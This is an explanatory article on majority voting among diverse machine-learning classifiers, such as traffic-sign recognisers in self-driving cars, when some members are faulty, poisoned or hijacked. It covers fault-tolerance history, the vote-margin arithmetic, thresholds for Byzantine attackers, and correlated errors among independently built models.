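# Voting among diverse machine-learning classifiers when some members are faulty or hostile

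## What a vote among classifiers is, and how its members can fail

Voting among classifiers is a way to keep an automated judgement correct when one of the models behind it breaks down or falls under an attacker's control. Several models receive the same input, each gives an answer, and a separate component counts the answers and passes on the winner. Computer engineers worked out the arithmetic for circuits more than sixty years ago. Researchers now apply it to machine learning, especially to the systems that self-driving cars use to recognise their surroundings. A vote can override a fault confined to a few models, but if most of them share the fault, their wrong answer wins.

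### From a stop sign to an output

A car might have three models for recognising traffic signs. Each is a *classifier*, a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of categories; the category it picks is its *label*. All three classifiers receive the same camera image of a stop sign. Each computes a *score vector*, a list with one number for every possible label, where a higher number means stronger support for that label (the numbers usually add up to 1). The first model's top score is 0.70 for "stop", and the second's is 0.55, also for "stop". The third model has a corrupted memory and gives 0.98 to "speed limit 50". Each model sends only its top label to the *voter*, the component that counts the votes. Two of the three labels match, so the voter outputs "stop" and the car brakes.

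The 0.98 had no effect because a plain vote ignores the scores, but other schemes use them. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) compares majority voting with weighted voting and "soft" voting, which uses the scores directly, in a recogniser made of three image networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0).

Each classifier in the vote is a *member*, and n is the number of members. A *healthy* member works as trained but is still wrong on some inputs. Its accuracy is a, and its error rate is e = 1 − a. A *compromised* member may output anything because of a fault or an attacker, and f is the number of compromised members. In the car, n = 3 and f = 1.

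The vote in the car *masked* the fault, meaning that the output was right although one member was wrong. *Detecting* a fault means establishing that something is wrong, perhaps without determining the right output. A vote can mask a fault without anyone finding the faulty member. *Diversity and Adjudication* (Boiten, 2015) makes this point about votes among three programs, on the condition that at most one of them is faulty. If two members had agreed on "speed limit 50", the same voter would have sent that label to the brakes without any warning.

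Among three votes, either at least two match or all three differ, but larger groups can split in more ways and need more precise terms. A label has a *majority* when more than half of the members vote for it, and a *plurality* when it has more votes than any other label. If seven members split 3–2–2, the leading label has a plurality but no majority, and the *vote gap* (the winner's votes minus the runner-up's) is one. The result can also depend on how the votes are grouped. Boiten gives the example of nine versions in three groups of three, where each group votes and the group winners then vote again. Five of the nine can favour one answer and still lose if three of them are in one group and the other two are each outvoted two to one in the other groups, as in a gerrymandered election.

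When no label has a majority, the voter can pick one anyway or *abstain*, which means giving no output because too few members agree. Boiten objects to picking one silently on grounds of dependability, because if three versions give three different answers, at least two are wrong, and it may be better to return an explicit error. Abstaining is a problem in a moving car, which has to do something in the meantime. A voter that abstains on every hard picture will rarely be wrong but may be useless.

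All of this depends on the voter. A *trusted voter* is one assumed never to fail or be attacked. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues make this assumption for a three-member system in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*. They argue that the voter is simple enough to run inside a formally verified hypervisor (a thin layer of software beneath the operating system, mathematically proven correct) or to be built entirely in hardware. The assumption seems fair for a component that compares three labels, but it becomes less convincing as the counting rule grows more complex. Boiten warns that a complex rule can defeat the purpose by adding failures of its own.

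### Ensembles and N-version systems

Machine-learning practitioners have long combined models for a different reason, to improve accuracy. An *ensemble* in this sense is a group of learners trained to predict better together than they do individually. The individual learners can be weak, and one may even be useless alone.

An *N-version system* runs several differently built versions of one function and compares their outputs, so that the function still works if one version fails. Wen and colleagues distinguish these systems by their approach to training. The designer takes already trained models as black boxes and works on what happens when they run. Each model should be able to do the whole job, because the others may have to outvote it or continue without it.

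Ensembles built for accuracy and ensembles built to survive faulty members overlap a good deal in practice. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends against identical copies of a model, which could all fail in the same way, and lists different architectures, training data subsets and random starting points as sources of variety. Training one architecture from several starting points is also a standard way to build an accurate ensemble. The two kinds of system are therefore distinguished by what is claimed about them, since their construction can be the same. High average accuracy on a test set supports the claim that an ensemble predicts well, but it is weak evidence that the ensemble survives a hijacked member, because the test is normally run with no member hijacked.

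Researchers are still working out what to measure. An object detector locates and labels several things in one picture, so comparing a single label from each detector isn't enough to tell whether they agree. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes new metrics for this case.

### Where the idea comes from

The three-member vote comes directly from *triple modular redundancy*, which Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) analysed for computers in space and military use in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*. The scheme replaces a circuit with three identical ones and a two-out-of-three voter, which John von Neumann had earlier called a "majority organ". If each module works with probability R, and the modules fail independently, the trio works with probability 3R² − 2R³. This is higher than R only when R is above 0.5. At R = 0.9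 the trio works with probability 0.972, but at R = 0.4 the probability is 0.352.

Lyons and Vanderkulk also calculated how imperfect voters affect reliability. Their example is a computer that has a 37 percent chance of finishing its mission without redundancy. Dividing it into 60 modules, each triplicated and followed by perfect voters, raises that chance to 95 percent, and dividing it further can bring the chance arbitrarily close to 100 percent. If the voting circuits work 99.9 percent of the time, the chance peaks at about 98.8 percent, with roughly 1,000 modules. Beyond that, the added voters reduce reliability, which approaches zero as the number of modules grows. Lyons and Vanderkulk's solution was to triplicate the voters too.

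Running identical copies works for hardware because chips wear out at random, but every copy of a program contains the same bugs. De Florio (2016), in *Application-level Fault-Tolerance Protocols*, credits Brian Randell with concluding in 1975 that software needs redundancy of design. Avizienis (1990), the founder of N-version programming, recounts in *Software Fault Tolerance* that a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, began the work that led to it in the same year. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification. The teams may not talk to each other and must send every question in writing through a coordinating team. This is meant to lower the chance that two versions produce similar wrong results at the same moment. Two versions are enough to detect a disagreement, but settling it takes a third. Avizienis names the flight-control computers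 of the Boeing 737-300 and of Airbus airliners as systems with diverse hardware and software. He traces the principle back to 1834, when Dionysius Lardner advised having separate computers do the same calculation, preferably by different methods. He also notes that defects in the shared specification push otherwise independent teams towards related faults. For classifiers, shared training data pose much the same risk.

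*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the most pessimistic description of a faulty part. Some of the generals surrounding a city are traitors, and the loyal ones must agree on a plan even though a traitor may tell one colleague "attack" and another "retreat". Lamport later wrote that he mainly wanted to give a new name to a problem he thought important, because he had noticed that a good story attracts attention.

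A *Byzantine fault* is a fault with no limit on behaviour, so a faulty part may even send different messages to different recipients. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, contrast it with a crash fault, in which a part works properly until it stops responding. The Byzantine model covers both honest malfunction and an attacker who takes over parts undetected and has them collude. With one trusted voter, a compromised member gains nothing from sending conflicting messages because there is only one recipient, and 2f + 1 members are enough to outvote f compromised ones. Without a trusted voter, the members must reach agreement among themselves, which takes 3f + 1 members if they use ordinary unsigned messages.

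Lamport and colleagues write that majority voting assumes all nonfaulty processors produce the same output, which holds if they run the same computation on the same input. This premise of the older theory does not carry over to classifiers that are designed to differ. Two healthy members can label the same picture differently, and both can be wrong, so a majority of healthy members does not guarantee a majority of correct votes.

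### Four ways for members to fail

De Florio observes that a fault-tolerant program tolerates, at best, the faults in its fault model, and is as vulnerable as any other program to the rest. For a vote among classifiers, the most useful thing to know about a fault is how many members its cause can affect. When one cause makes several members fail on the same input, engineers call this a *common-mode failure*.

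Healthy members still make errors. Wen and colleagues trained three networks on a public collection of German traffic-sign photographs and measured accuracies of 96.0 percent for AlexNet, 93.0 percent for LeNet and 92.1 percent for ResNet50, so each misreads between 4 and 8 signs in a hundred with nothing wrong in its software or hardware. The cause is usually in the picture, such as glare or a branch across the sign. A difficult picture can mislead one member or all n of them, and healthy members err together more often than they would if their errors were independent.

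Takeover and hardware corruption change a member after its training. A particle strike can flip a bit in the stored weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes. An attacker can cause similar flips with a technique called rowhammer, or control the model's output by exploiting a hole in the software framework that runs it. To imitate such damage, Wen and colleagues overwrote a weight in one layer of each network with a random value, which lowered accuracy to between 75 and 77 percent. They chose the random seeds to make the three damaged networks about equally bad, so these figures illustrate a level of damage and do not estimate the average effect of a flipped bit. This damage is also far milder than what the definition of a compromised member allows, which includes a network that is right on every sign except the one an attacker cares about.

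A stray particle normally affects one member, but a vulnerability in a framework affects every member that runs on it, which is a good reason to isolate members from each other and build them on different software. Wen and colleagues add *rejuvenation*, in which the system restarts or replaces members from a clean copy, on a schedule or after a fault. The schedule matters because a missed deadline reveals a silent member, but a competent attacker keeps a hijacked member answering on time.

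Poisoned data compromises a member earlier, during training. An attacker slips altered or mislabelled examples into the training data, such as stop signs with a small yellow square and the label "speed limit". The resulting member runs exactly as it was trained to, but it counts as compromised because the attacker has chosen part of its behaviour. Inspecting its memory would reveal nothing, and restarting it from the stored copy would bring the poisoned behaviour back. A single poisoned batch can reach all n members if they train on the same data, but a single poisoned example reaches only one member if the designer gives each example to only one. Unusually among the four failures, the designer can therefore set the attack's reach in advance, though dividing the data loses some accuracy because each member learns from less of it.

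An altered input reaches every member of the vote. If someone puts a carefully designed sticker on a stop sign, all n classifiers receive a picture of it. The majority can then be wrong even though no member is broken and the number of compromised members, f, is 0. How many members the sticker fools depends on *transfer*, the tendency of an input made to fool one model to fool others as well. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested academic attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems and found that some succeeded every time against certain functions, but overall success was much lower than expected. The study attributes part of the gap to a "spatial memorization" design common in these products, so the low rate doesn't prove that the underlying classifiers resist the stickers.

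Wen and colleagues put altered inputs in the same fault model as bit flips and framework attacks, and their mathematical model then lets members become compromised one at a time. That suits bit flips, but it poorly suits an altered input such as a sticker on a sign, which reaches all the members at once and is still there after they restart. Better agreement among the members does not help either. Lamport and colleagues concede that when an input device is faulty, an agreement procedure can guarantee only that every processor uses the same input value, which may be meaningless.

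## How many compromised members a vote can absorb

When a fault affects only a few members, the size of the winner's lead determines how many of them the vote can absorb. This rule follows from arithmetic and holds for any classifiers and any attacker. It is harder to apply when healthy classifiers also make mistakes, because each mistake reduces the lead that protects against attackers.

### The vote-gap rule

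A compromised member does the most damage by moving its vote from the label that would otherwise win to the runner-up. The winner loses one vote and the runner-up gains one, so the gap between them shrinks by 2. (Moving a vote from a third label to the runner-up shrinks it by only 1.) Together, f compromised members can shrink the gap by at most 2f, so the winner is safe if the gap with no members compromised exceeds 2f. If that gap is exactly 2f, the attackers may be able to force a tie, and the result then depends on the tie-breaking rule.

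If seven members split 5–2, the gap is 3. One changed vote makes it 4–3 and the winner stays the same, but two make it 3–4 and the other class wins. In a 3–2–2 split, moving one vote from the winner to either runner-up changes the result.

The voter can use the rule even though it never receives the untampered votes. If the gap in the votes it does receive exceeds 2f, then undoing any f changes would leave the same winner. The voter can check this on every input without knowing which members are compromised. Proofs against poisoned training data use the same arithmetic. A passed check means that the attackers did not decide the outcome, but the outcome may still be wrong. With five members and f = 2, the gap must exceed 4, so only a unanimous vote passes. If the three healthy members all misread the sign and the two attackers join them, the 5–0 vote passes and the car acts on the wrong label.

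The check also makes the voter abstain more often. Suppose that there are two possible labels and that five healthy members are each right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. They are unanimous on only about 59 percent of inputs. Protection against two attackers requires unanimity, so the voter would abstain on about 41 percent of inputs even without an attack. Protection against one attacker requires at least four members to agree, and the voter would abstain on about 8 percent.

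### Healthy mistakes use up the margin

The familiar rule that n = 2f + 1 members can outvote f compromised ones compares f + 1 healthy votes with f hostile ones. It works only if every healthy member is right. Let w be the number of healthy members that are wrong on a particular input. With two labels, the right label gets n − f − w votes and the wrong one can get f + w, so the vote is certain to be right only if

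n > 2(f + w).

A mistake by a healthy member harms the vote exactly as much as a hijacked member does. If a car has three classifiers and one is hijacked (n = 3, f = 1), there is no room for a mistake by either of the other two.

With more than two labels, the healthy members' mistakes may be split among several wrong labels, which makes it easier for the right label to win. The attackers do best by all voting for the wrong label that already has the most votes. If w₁ healthy members chose that label, the condition for the right label to win becomes n > 2f + w + w₁. With nine members, two attackers and three healthy mistakes, the right label gets four votes. If there are only two labels, it loses 4–5. If the three mistakes fall on three different labels, the attackers can raise one of those labels to only three votes, so the right label wins.

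How often the condition fails depends on how accurate the healthy members are. The simplest model has two labels, healthy members that err independently at rate e, and attackers that always vote wrong. Magureanu and Usher (2024), in *Consensus learning*, call such an attacker "perfectly malicious": it knows the right label of every input and always reports the wrong one. The vote is then right when more than half of all n members are healthy and right. For odd n, the probability is

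Σ C(n − f, j) aʲ eⁿ⁻ᶠ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (n + 1)/2 to n − f,

where C(n − f, j) is the number of ways to choose which j healthy members are right. At a = 0.9 this gives the following accuracies for the whole vote.

| Always-wrong members | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 7 | n = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 72.9% | 91.9% | 97.4% |
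| 3 | 0% | 0% | 65.6% | 88.6% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 59.0% |

In the five-member column, a vote with no attacker needs at least three correct members, which happens 99.1 percent of the time. With one attacker, at least three of the remaining four must be right, which happens 94.8 percent of the time. With two attackers, all three healthy members must be right, which happens 72.9 percent of the time (0.9³). By the counting rule, five members can tolerate two attackers, since 5 = 2 × 2 + 1, but the vote is then much less accurate than one healthy classifier alone, which is right 90 percent of the time.

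The vote is still worth keeping, because nobody knows in advance which members are healthy, and picking one of the five at random would give the right label only 54 percent of the time. But 2f + 1 is a poor size to build. At that size all f + 1 healthy members must be right, so the accuracy is aᶠ⁺¹, which is below a for any classifier that ever errs. The figures 81.0, 72.9, 65.6 and 59.0 along the lower edge of the table are successive powers of 0.9. When a is 0.9, the smallest odd-sized vote that beats a single healthy member has five members against one attacker, seven against two and eleven against three.

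### The jury theorem and its version with attackers

The top row of the table is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, a result from the eighteenth century. It concerns an odd number of voters who choose between two options, err independently, and are each right with the same probability a. If a is above one half, the majority is more accurate than a single voter (or equally accurate, if there is only one voter or the voters are never wrong), and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the number of voters grows. If a is below one half, the reverse holds, and a large jury is almost certainly wrong.

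Magureanu and Usher credit Hansen and Salamon with applying the theorem to machine learning. They define its equal-accuracy condition for a specific input. A classifier with 90 percent accuracy on a test set may be right almost every time on clear pictures but less than half the time on foggy ones, where adding more such classifiers makes the vote worse.

Attackers change the theorem's threshold. Suppose that a share f/n of the members always votes wrong and that the system grows while this share stays the same. The right label's share of the vote settles near a(1 − f/n), and it has to stay above one half. Rearranging gives

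f/n < 1 − 1/(2a).

The compromised share must stay below 44 percent at a = 0.9, below 29 percent at a = 0.7, and below 17 percent at a = 0.6. At a = 0.5, the vote can absorb no attackers. The limit reaches the one half that the 2f + 1 rule suggests only when the uncompromised members are perfect.

The 44 percent threshold applies to very large votes, and a small vote can do badly even when its share of attackers is well below that. With two attackers among five members, or 40 percent, the vote was right only 72.9 percent of the time. At the same share, accuracy rises to 81.6 percent with 25 members and 89.4 percent with 55. The vote needs 65 members to reach 91.1 percent and outperform one healthy member. Anyone is unlikely to run 65 networks in a car, and 65 networks with independent errors would be hard to find because classifiers trained on similar data tend to fail on the same pictures.

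With many labels, what matters is the lead over the strongest wrong label. Let b be the share of healthy votes that goes to the commonest wrong label, and let all the attackers vote for it too. The right label stays ahead as long as (1 − f/n)a > f/n + (1 − f/n)b, which gives

f/n < (a − b)/(1 + a − b).

With two labels, b = 1 − a and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If healthy members' mistakes are spread over several labels, the vote can absorb more compromised members. At a = 0.6, the limit rises from 17 percent with two labels to 35 percent if only 5 percent of healthy votes go to the most common wrong label. Healthy members that are usually wrong can still produce a correct plurality. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, the limit is about 23 percent. The limit never exceeds one half, however many labels there are.

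This formula is a special case of a condition in *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification* (Aeeneh, Zlatanov and Yu, 2023), which allows each voter its own pattern of errors and requires only that voters err independently. For a given true label, the error rate falls exponentially to zero as voters are added if a randomly chosen voter is more likely to name that label than any other single label. If some wrong label is more likely, the error rate goes to 100 percent. Always-wrong attackers fit the model even when they collude, because each casts a fixed vote once the true label is given, and fixed votes are statistically independent.

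The condition applies to each true label separately, so an attack can succeed on some labels and fail on others. If healthy members recognize stop signs reliably but often confuse "speed limit 80" with "speed limit 50", the same attackers may be too few to affect stop signs but numerous enough to decide the vote on every 80 sign. Aeeneh and colleagues show that if all the labels are equally common, the overall error rate converges to the fraction of labels for which the condition fails. If it fails for one label out of 40, the error rate converges to 2.5 percent, with all the errors on one kind of sign, which would be hard to notice from average accuracy.

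Magureanu and Usher compare a single majority vote with Slush, a protocol in which each member repeatedly asks a few randomly chosen others for their current label and adopts a label if enough of them name it. They prove that the majority vote is more accurate when some members are perfectly malicious, assuming two labels, independent healthy members with the same accuracy above one half, and fewer attackers than the number of matching answers needed to adopt a label. The two methods are equally accurate only when that number is a bare majority of all members. Under these assumptions, a designer who has a trusted voter to count the labels gains no accuracy by replacing it with this kind of consultation.

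Members that give one wrong answer and then stop responding may be an exception. Slush drops them, while a central count keeps their wrong votes. Magureanu and Usher conjecture that Slush can therefore do better than a central count when the healthy members are only moderately accurate. They support this with numerical results but have not proved it.

### Attackers who do not know the answer

A perfectly malicious member needs the right label, but a hijacked classifier usually has only its own reading of the picture. Research on *distributed detection*, in which many sensors report to one "fusion centre" that acts as the voter, therefore often assumes a weaker attacker, which reports a different label from the one it computed. With two labels, such an attacker votes correctly whenever its own reading is wrong. If two of five members are attackers of this kind and a = 0.9, the vote is right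 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.9 percent if the attackers have the right label.

The threshold for large votes also changes. The right label now gets a share of (1 − f/n)a from the healthy members and (f/n)(1 − a) from attackers that vote for it by mistake. If a is above one half, the sum stays above one half for any f/n below one half. At a = 0.9, the limit rises from 44 percent to 50 percent only because the attackers no longer have access to the right label.

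When exactly half of the members are compromised and flip every report, a voter who cannot tell the members apart receives labels that are as likely to be wrong as right. The tally looks like a series of coin tosses whatever the right answer is, so no counting rule can recover that answer. The *blinding threshold* is the share of compromised members at which the reports carry no information about the right answer. Attackers who hold more than half of the members must flip a little less often to keep the voter blind. At 60 percent, a voter who knew that they flipped every report could reverse the result, but flipping five reports in six leaves the voter with no information.

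Nadendla, Han and Varshney (2013), in *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, extend the threshold to M possible reports. Their attackers know neither the truth nor the cut-off points by which the sensors turn measurements into reports. The most efficient way for them to blind the voter is to replace each report with one of the other M − 1, all equally likely. For a member picked at random, the original report then arrives intact with probability 1 − f/n, and each alternative arrives with probability (f/n)/(M − 1). These are equal when

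f/n = (M − 1)/M.

When the share of compromised members reaches a threshold, every report is equally likely, whatever the members observed. That threshold is 50 percent for two possible reports, 75 percent for four, and 99.6 percent for 256.

A plurality vote among many labels can fail with fewer hijacked members than these figures suggest, because they mark the point at which the votes no longer carry any information about the right label. Suppose that 60 members out of 100 report "speed limit 50" on every input. On a stop sign, 36 of the 40 healthy members say "stop", and "speed limit 50" wins 60 to 36. Someone who knew about the 60 false votes could subtract them and recover the right answer, but a plain plurality vote counts them all. The attackers don't need to know the right label, as long as it isn't "speed limit 50". For attackers who concentrate their votes like this, the relevant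 limit is (a − b)/(1 + a − b), which is always below one half. More labels help against attackers who scatter their votes, but an attacker who wants a particular wrong output has no reason to scatter them.

The threshold also depends on how reports reach the voter. Yang and colleagues list results for several layouts. In a tree, where members pass their reports to the voter through other members, an attacker reaches that threshold by capturing half of the members directly below the voter. In another layout, each member can send a copy of its report through one other member, and under certain conditions the voter then keeps some information even if nearly every member is compromised. Both results assume that the voter is honest.

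### What a record of past votes adds

All of these limits assume that each input is voted on separately. A car's classifiers read one sign after another, so a voter that keeps a record can check for members that disagree with the others suspiciously often.

In the five-member example, an always-wrong member can be identified quickly by how often it disagrees with the vote's output. If there is one such member, it disagrees on 94.8 percent of inputs, while each healthy member disagrees on about 9.8 percent. With two, the figures are 72.9 and 17.1 percent, so twenty inputs should produce about 15 disagreements from each attacker and three or four from each healthy member. The vote may have been wrong on some inputs by then, but the attackers are fairly easy to identify.

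Nadendla and colleagues describe a scheme of this kind by Rawat and others, in which the voter counts each member's disagreements over a period and removes any member that exceeds a limit. Their own extension to many possible reports averages the squared distance between what a member sent and what it should have sent if the group's decision was right. A stricter limit removes more attackers but also expels more healthy members for ordinary mistakes. In an example with five sensors, they set the limit so that a healthy member has a 1 percent chance of being tagged as hostile.

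If there are only two labels and a hostile member always reports the opposite of its own reading, reversing its votes is better than expelling it, because expelling it throws away information. Reversing the votes of two such members makes them equivalent to ordinary healthy members, and the accuracy of the five-member vote returns to 99.1 percent.

By keeping a record of each member's reports, a voter can push attackers towards a weaker attack. Abrardo, Barni and colleagues study the attacker's dilemma in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (2015). An attacker that always flips its reading does the most damage to a simple vote count, but a voter who identifies it can reverse its reports and learn from them. An attacker that flips its reading at random half of the time sends pure noise, which a voter who identifies it can only ignore. Noise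 is far less harmful. When two members guess at random, the five-member vote is still right 91.8 percent of the time, slightly more often than one healthy member.

Abrardo and colleagues simulate twenty members with a 10 percent error rate and two labels. Their voter collects the reports on several inputs before deciding any of them. It computes how probable those reports would be under every possible sequence of true labels and every possible set of attackers, then picks the sequence of labels that best explains the reports. The voter has to assume how often the attackers flip their labels, so Abrardo and colleagues treat the problem as a game and report error rates at the equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The error rates below are for nine attackers among the twenty, when the voter is given that number.

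| Counting rule | Error rate, 4 inputs | Error rate, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Expelling suspects | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| A softer form of isolation | 12.5% | 3.7% |
| Joint decision over all inputs | 5.5% | 0.16% |

Every row has the same members and the same number of attackers, so the improvement comes from keeping a record of each member's votes. As expected, the attackers' best strategy depends on how easily they can be found. Nine attackers are hard to find from only four inputs, so their best strategy is to always flip their votes. With ten inputs, it is to mix always flipping and voting at random about equally often. Six attackers are easier to find, and their best strategy is to vote at random even with four inputs. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) repeats the finding that longer observation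 forces attackers to trade off disrupting the vote against staying hidden.

The figure of 0.16 percent comes at a price. A car cannot wait for ten signs before it responds to the first, so in driving the record would mostly help with later decisions. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is why the simulations stop at ten. (The number of possible sets of attackers is a smaller problem. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine members out of twenty, but Abrardo and colleagues reuse partial sums and get through them in about a hundred steps.)

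A more serious weakness is that the voter needs prior information about the attackers. In another version of the simulation, each member is compromised independently with probability 0.45, so the expected number of attackers is still nine but the actual number varies. The joint decision over ten inputs is then wrong 33.1 percent of the time, hardly better than a plain majority vote at 36.3 percent. Attackers outnumber healthy members about a quarter of the time, and the reports from a hostile majority look just like those from a healthy one with the labels swapped. If the voter is given only the information that attackers are a minority, the error rate is 0.07 percent. Almost all of the benefit therefore depends on the assumption that most members are healthy, which the votes themselves cannot confirm.

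*Deep Learning for Resilient Adversarial Decision Fusion in Byzantine Networks* (Kallas, 2024) describes a neural network trained to count the votes and reports no errors in the setting where the joint decision is wrong a third of the time. When the joint decision uses the attackers' true flipping rate, as it does at this equilibrium, no rule can achieve a lower error rate on such reports. The network's lower figure suggests that the two tests were not the same, and it would be unwise for a design to rely on the network to get past this limit.

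A record of past disagreements can also lead a voter to expel the healthy members. Suppose that three of the five members are always wrong. The output is then always wrong, the attackers never disagree with it, and each healthy member disagrees 90 percent of the time. A voter that expels frequent dissenters would expel the two healthy members. Aeeneh and colleagues describe the same feedback loop in "truth discovery" algorithms, which estimate each member's reliability from past votes without learning the right answers, and then weight the votes accordingly. This weighting tends to improve on the plain vote when the plain vote is usually right, but makes the result worse when it is usually wrong. Even with a healthy majority, a few unlucky errors at the start can give unreliable members extra weight, and their votes then confirm one another.

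The solution is to compare members with something other than the vote. Abrardo and colleagues mention an earlier scheme that compares each member's behaviour with the known behaviour of honest members. It works even when most members are compromised, but it needs a very long record. For classifiers, occasional test pictures with known labels could serve as a similar reference, provided that a compromised member cannot recognise them as tests.

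Attackers can also make their voting records misleading. Kallas models attackers who agree on a false sequence of labels and report it with the same error rate that honest members have. Each attacker then agrees with its allies as often as honest members agree with each other, and with two labels and no outside reference, only the size of the two groups distinguishes them. Abrardo and colleagues also assume that an attacker flips its readings at the same rate on every input, and suggest studying attackers who lie only in uncertain cases, where one vote is most likely to matter. A member that is right on every sign except the one the attacker cares about can build up an excellent record for months, because the voter has no disagreement to detect until that sign appears.

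## Mistakes that healthy members share

The accuracies calculated so far assume that healthy members err independently, but classifiers trained for the same job rarely do. *Error dependence* (d) is the chance that one member errs on an input, given that another does. If errors are independent, d equals the ordinary error rate e. If d is 1, the members make the same mistakes, and a vote among them is no more accurate than a single member.

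### Two wrong out of three

Suppose that three members have the same error rate and that d is the same for every pair. The vote fails when at least two members are wrong. (They might give two different wrong labels and leave the voter without a majority, but the formula counts that as a failure too.) The chance that a particular pair errs together is de. Suppose also that the remaining member joins them with probability d, the same chance as if only one member had erred. All three are then wrong with probability d²e, which leaves de − d²e, or de(1 − d), for the inputs that only this pair gets wrong. There are three possible pairs, so the failure rate of the vote is

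3de(1 − d) + d²e.

Wen and colleagues take this formula from earlier work on N-version software. When d = e, it reduces to 3e² − 2e³, the failure rate of Lyons and Vanderkulk's triplicated circuit.

For their driving study, Wen and colleagues measured an average e of 0.063 and a d of 0.37 on three traffic-sign networks. With these values the vote fails on about 5.3 percent of pictures. It would fail on 1.1 percent if the errors were independent, and a single network fails on 6.3 percent. Running three networks therefore removes about a sixth of the errors, where independence would have removed more than four fifths. (Wen and colleagues print a reliability of 98.9 percent for three healthy members, but the equation behind that figure has a misplaced bracket. The formula above gives 94.7 percent.)

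Voting can also add errors, because it overrules a member that is the only one right as well as a member that is the only one wrong. In this model the two cases are equally common at d = 0.5, where the vote fails exactly as often as one member. When d is between 0.5 and 1, the vote fails more often than one member.

The 5.3 percent is only an estimate, partly because the three networks are not equally accurate. Wen and colleagues calculate d for each pair by dividing the number of shared errors by the larger of the two error counts, and then average over the pairs. The result is lower than the chance that the weaker network repeats a mistake of the stronger one. The assumption about the remaining member is also doubtful, because a picture that two networks misclassify is probably hard, and the third is quite likely to misclassify it too. For a given d, this makes the vote more accurate than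 the formula predicts, since fewer pictures get exactly two wrong votes when the errors are concentrated on the same few pictures. Anyone with a labelled test set can count the pictures that at least two members get wrong instead of using the formula.

Adding members helps less than one might hope. If every member misreads a share c of all inputs, the vote is wrong on those inputs for any n, and its error rate can't fall below c. Suppose that each member errs on 6.3 percent of pictures, that 2 percent of pictures fool all of them, and that their other errors are independent. Three members then fail on 2.5 percent of pictures, five on 2.1 percent and a hundred and one on 2.0 percent. (An attacker who alters a picture to fool every member raises c on purpose.)

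### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

It seems that members should err independently if their developers never speak to each other. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that this does not follow. Their model concerns versions of a program, but it works equally well for classifiers. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions that separate teams develop both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, they fail together at a rate of

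average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the rate under independence. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, so in practice the versions fail together more often than they would under independence, even when the teams have no contact.

Suppose that 90 percent of pictures are easy and 10 percent are hard, and that each member has a 2 percent chance of misclassifying an easy picture and a 45 percent chance of misclassifying a hard one. The average error rate is again 6.3 percent. Two members err together on about 2.1 percent of pictures, compared with 0.4 percent under independence, and d is 0.33. The mixture of easy and hard pictures is therefore enough to produce a value close to the 0.37 measured on traffic signs.

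In a very large vote between two labels, the jury theorem applies to each picture separately. The hard pictures still get a correct majority if each member has a 45 percent chance of misclassifying them, but not if the chance is 55 percent. At 55 percent, one member's error rate is 7.3 percent and the large vote's is close to 10 percent. Inputs that most members misclassify limit the vote's accuracy, even if some members get them right.

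Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that come from different development methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and one version from each method fail together at a rate of

(average of θ_A)(average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose that half of the pictures have glare and half have fog. Method A misreads 10 percent of the glare pictures and 2.6 percent of the foggy ones, and method B does the reverse. Each has an average error rate of 6.3 percent, but they err together on 0.26 percent of pictures, compared with 0.40 percent under independence.

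In principle, a designer can build a group whose members make mistakes together less often than they would if their errors were independent. Keeping the teams apart doesn't produce this result. The methods have to be prone to errors on different inputs, and the designer needs evidence that they are.

### Twenty-seven students and forty-eight coding agents

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, without communicating. The program had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile, and its output had 241 bits. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted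 a failure whenever any output bit differed from that of a reference program.

At least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. On a few inputs, eight programs failed. The same team later traced most of these joint failures to a small number of faults, mainly in the geometric calculations.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They gave the original specification to five coding agents (systems in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code), using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. These programs are not classifiers, so their failure rates have no bearing on those of a vision network, but the experiment shows in detail how voting affects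 shared and unshared faults.

Of the agents' 48 programs, 27 never failed on a million inputs. The others failed together far more often than expected, with at least two programs failing on 429 inputs instead of the expected 115. Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible votes among three of the programs. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and votes failed 131 times. Of the votes, 68 percent never failed, compared with 56 percent of the single programs. They conclude that N-version programming is worthwhile even when faults are correlated.

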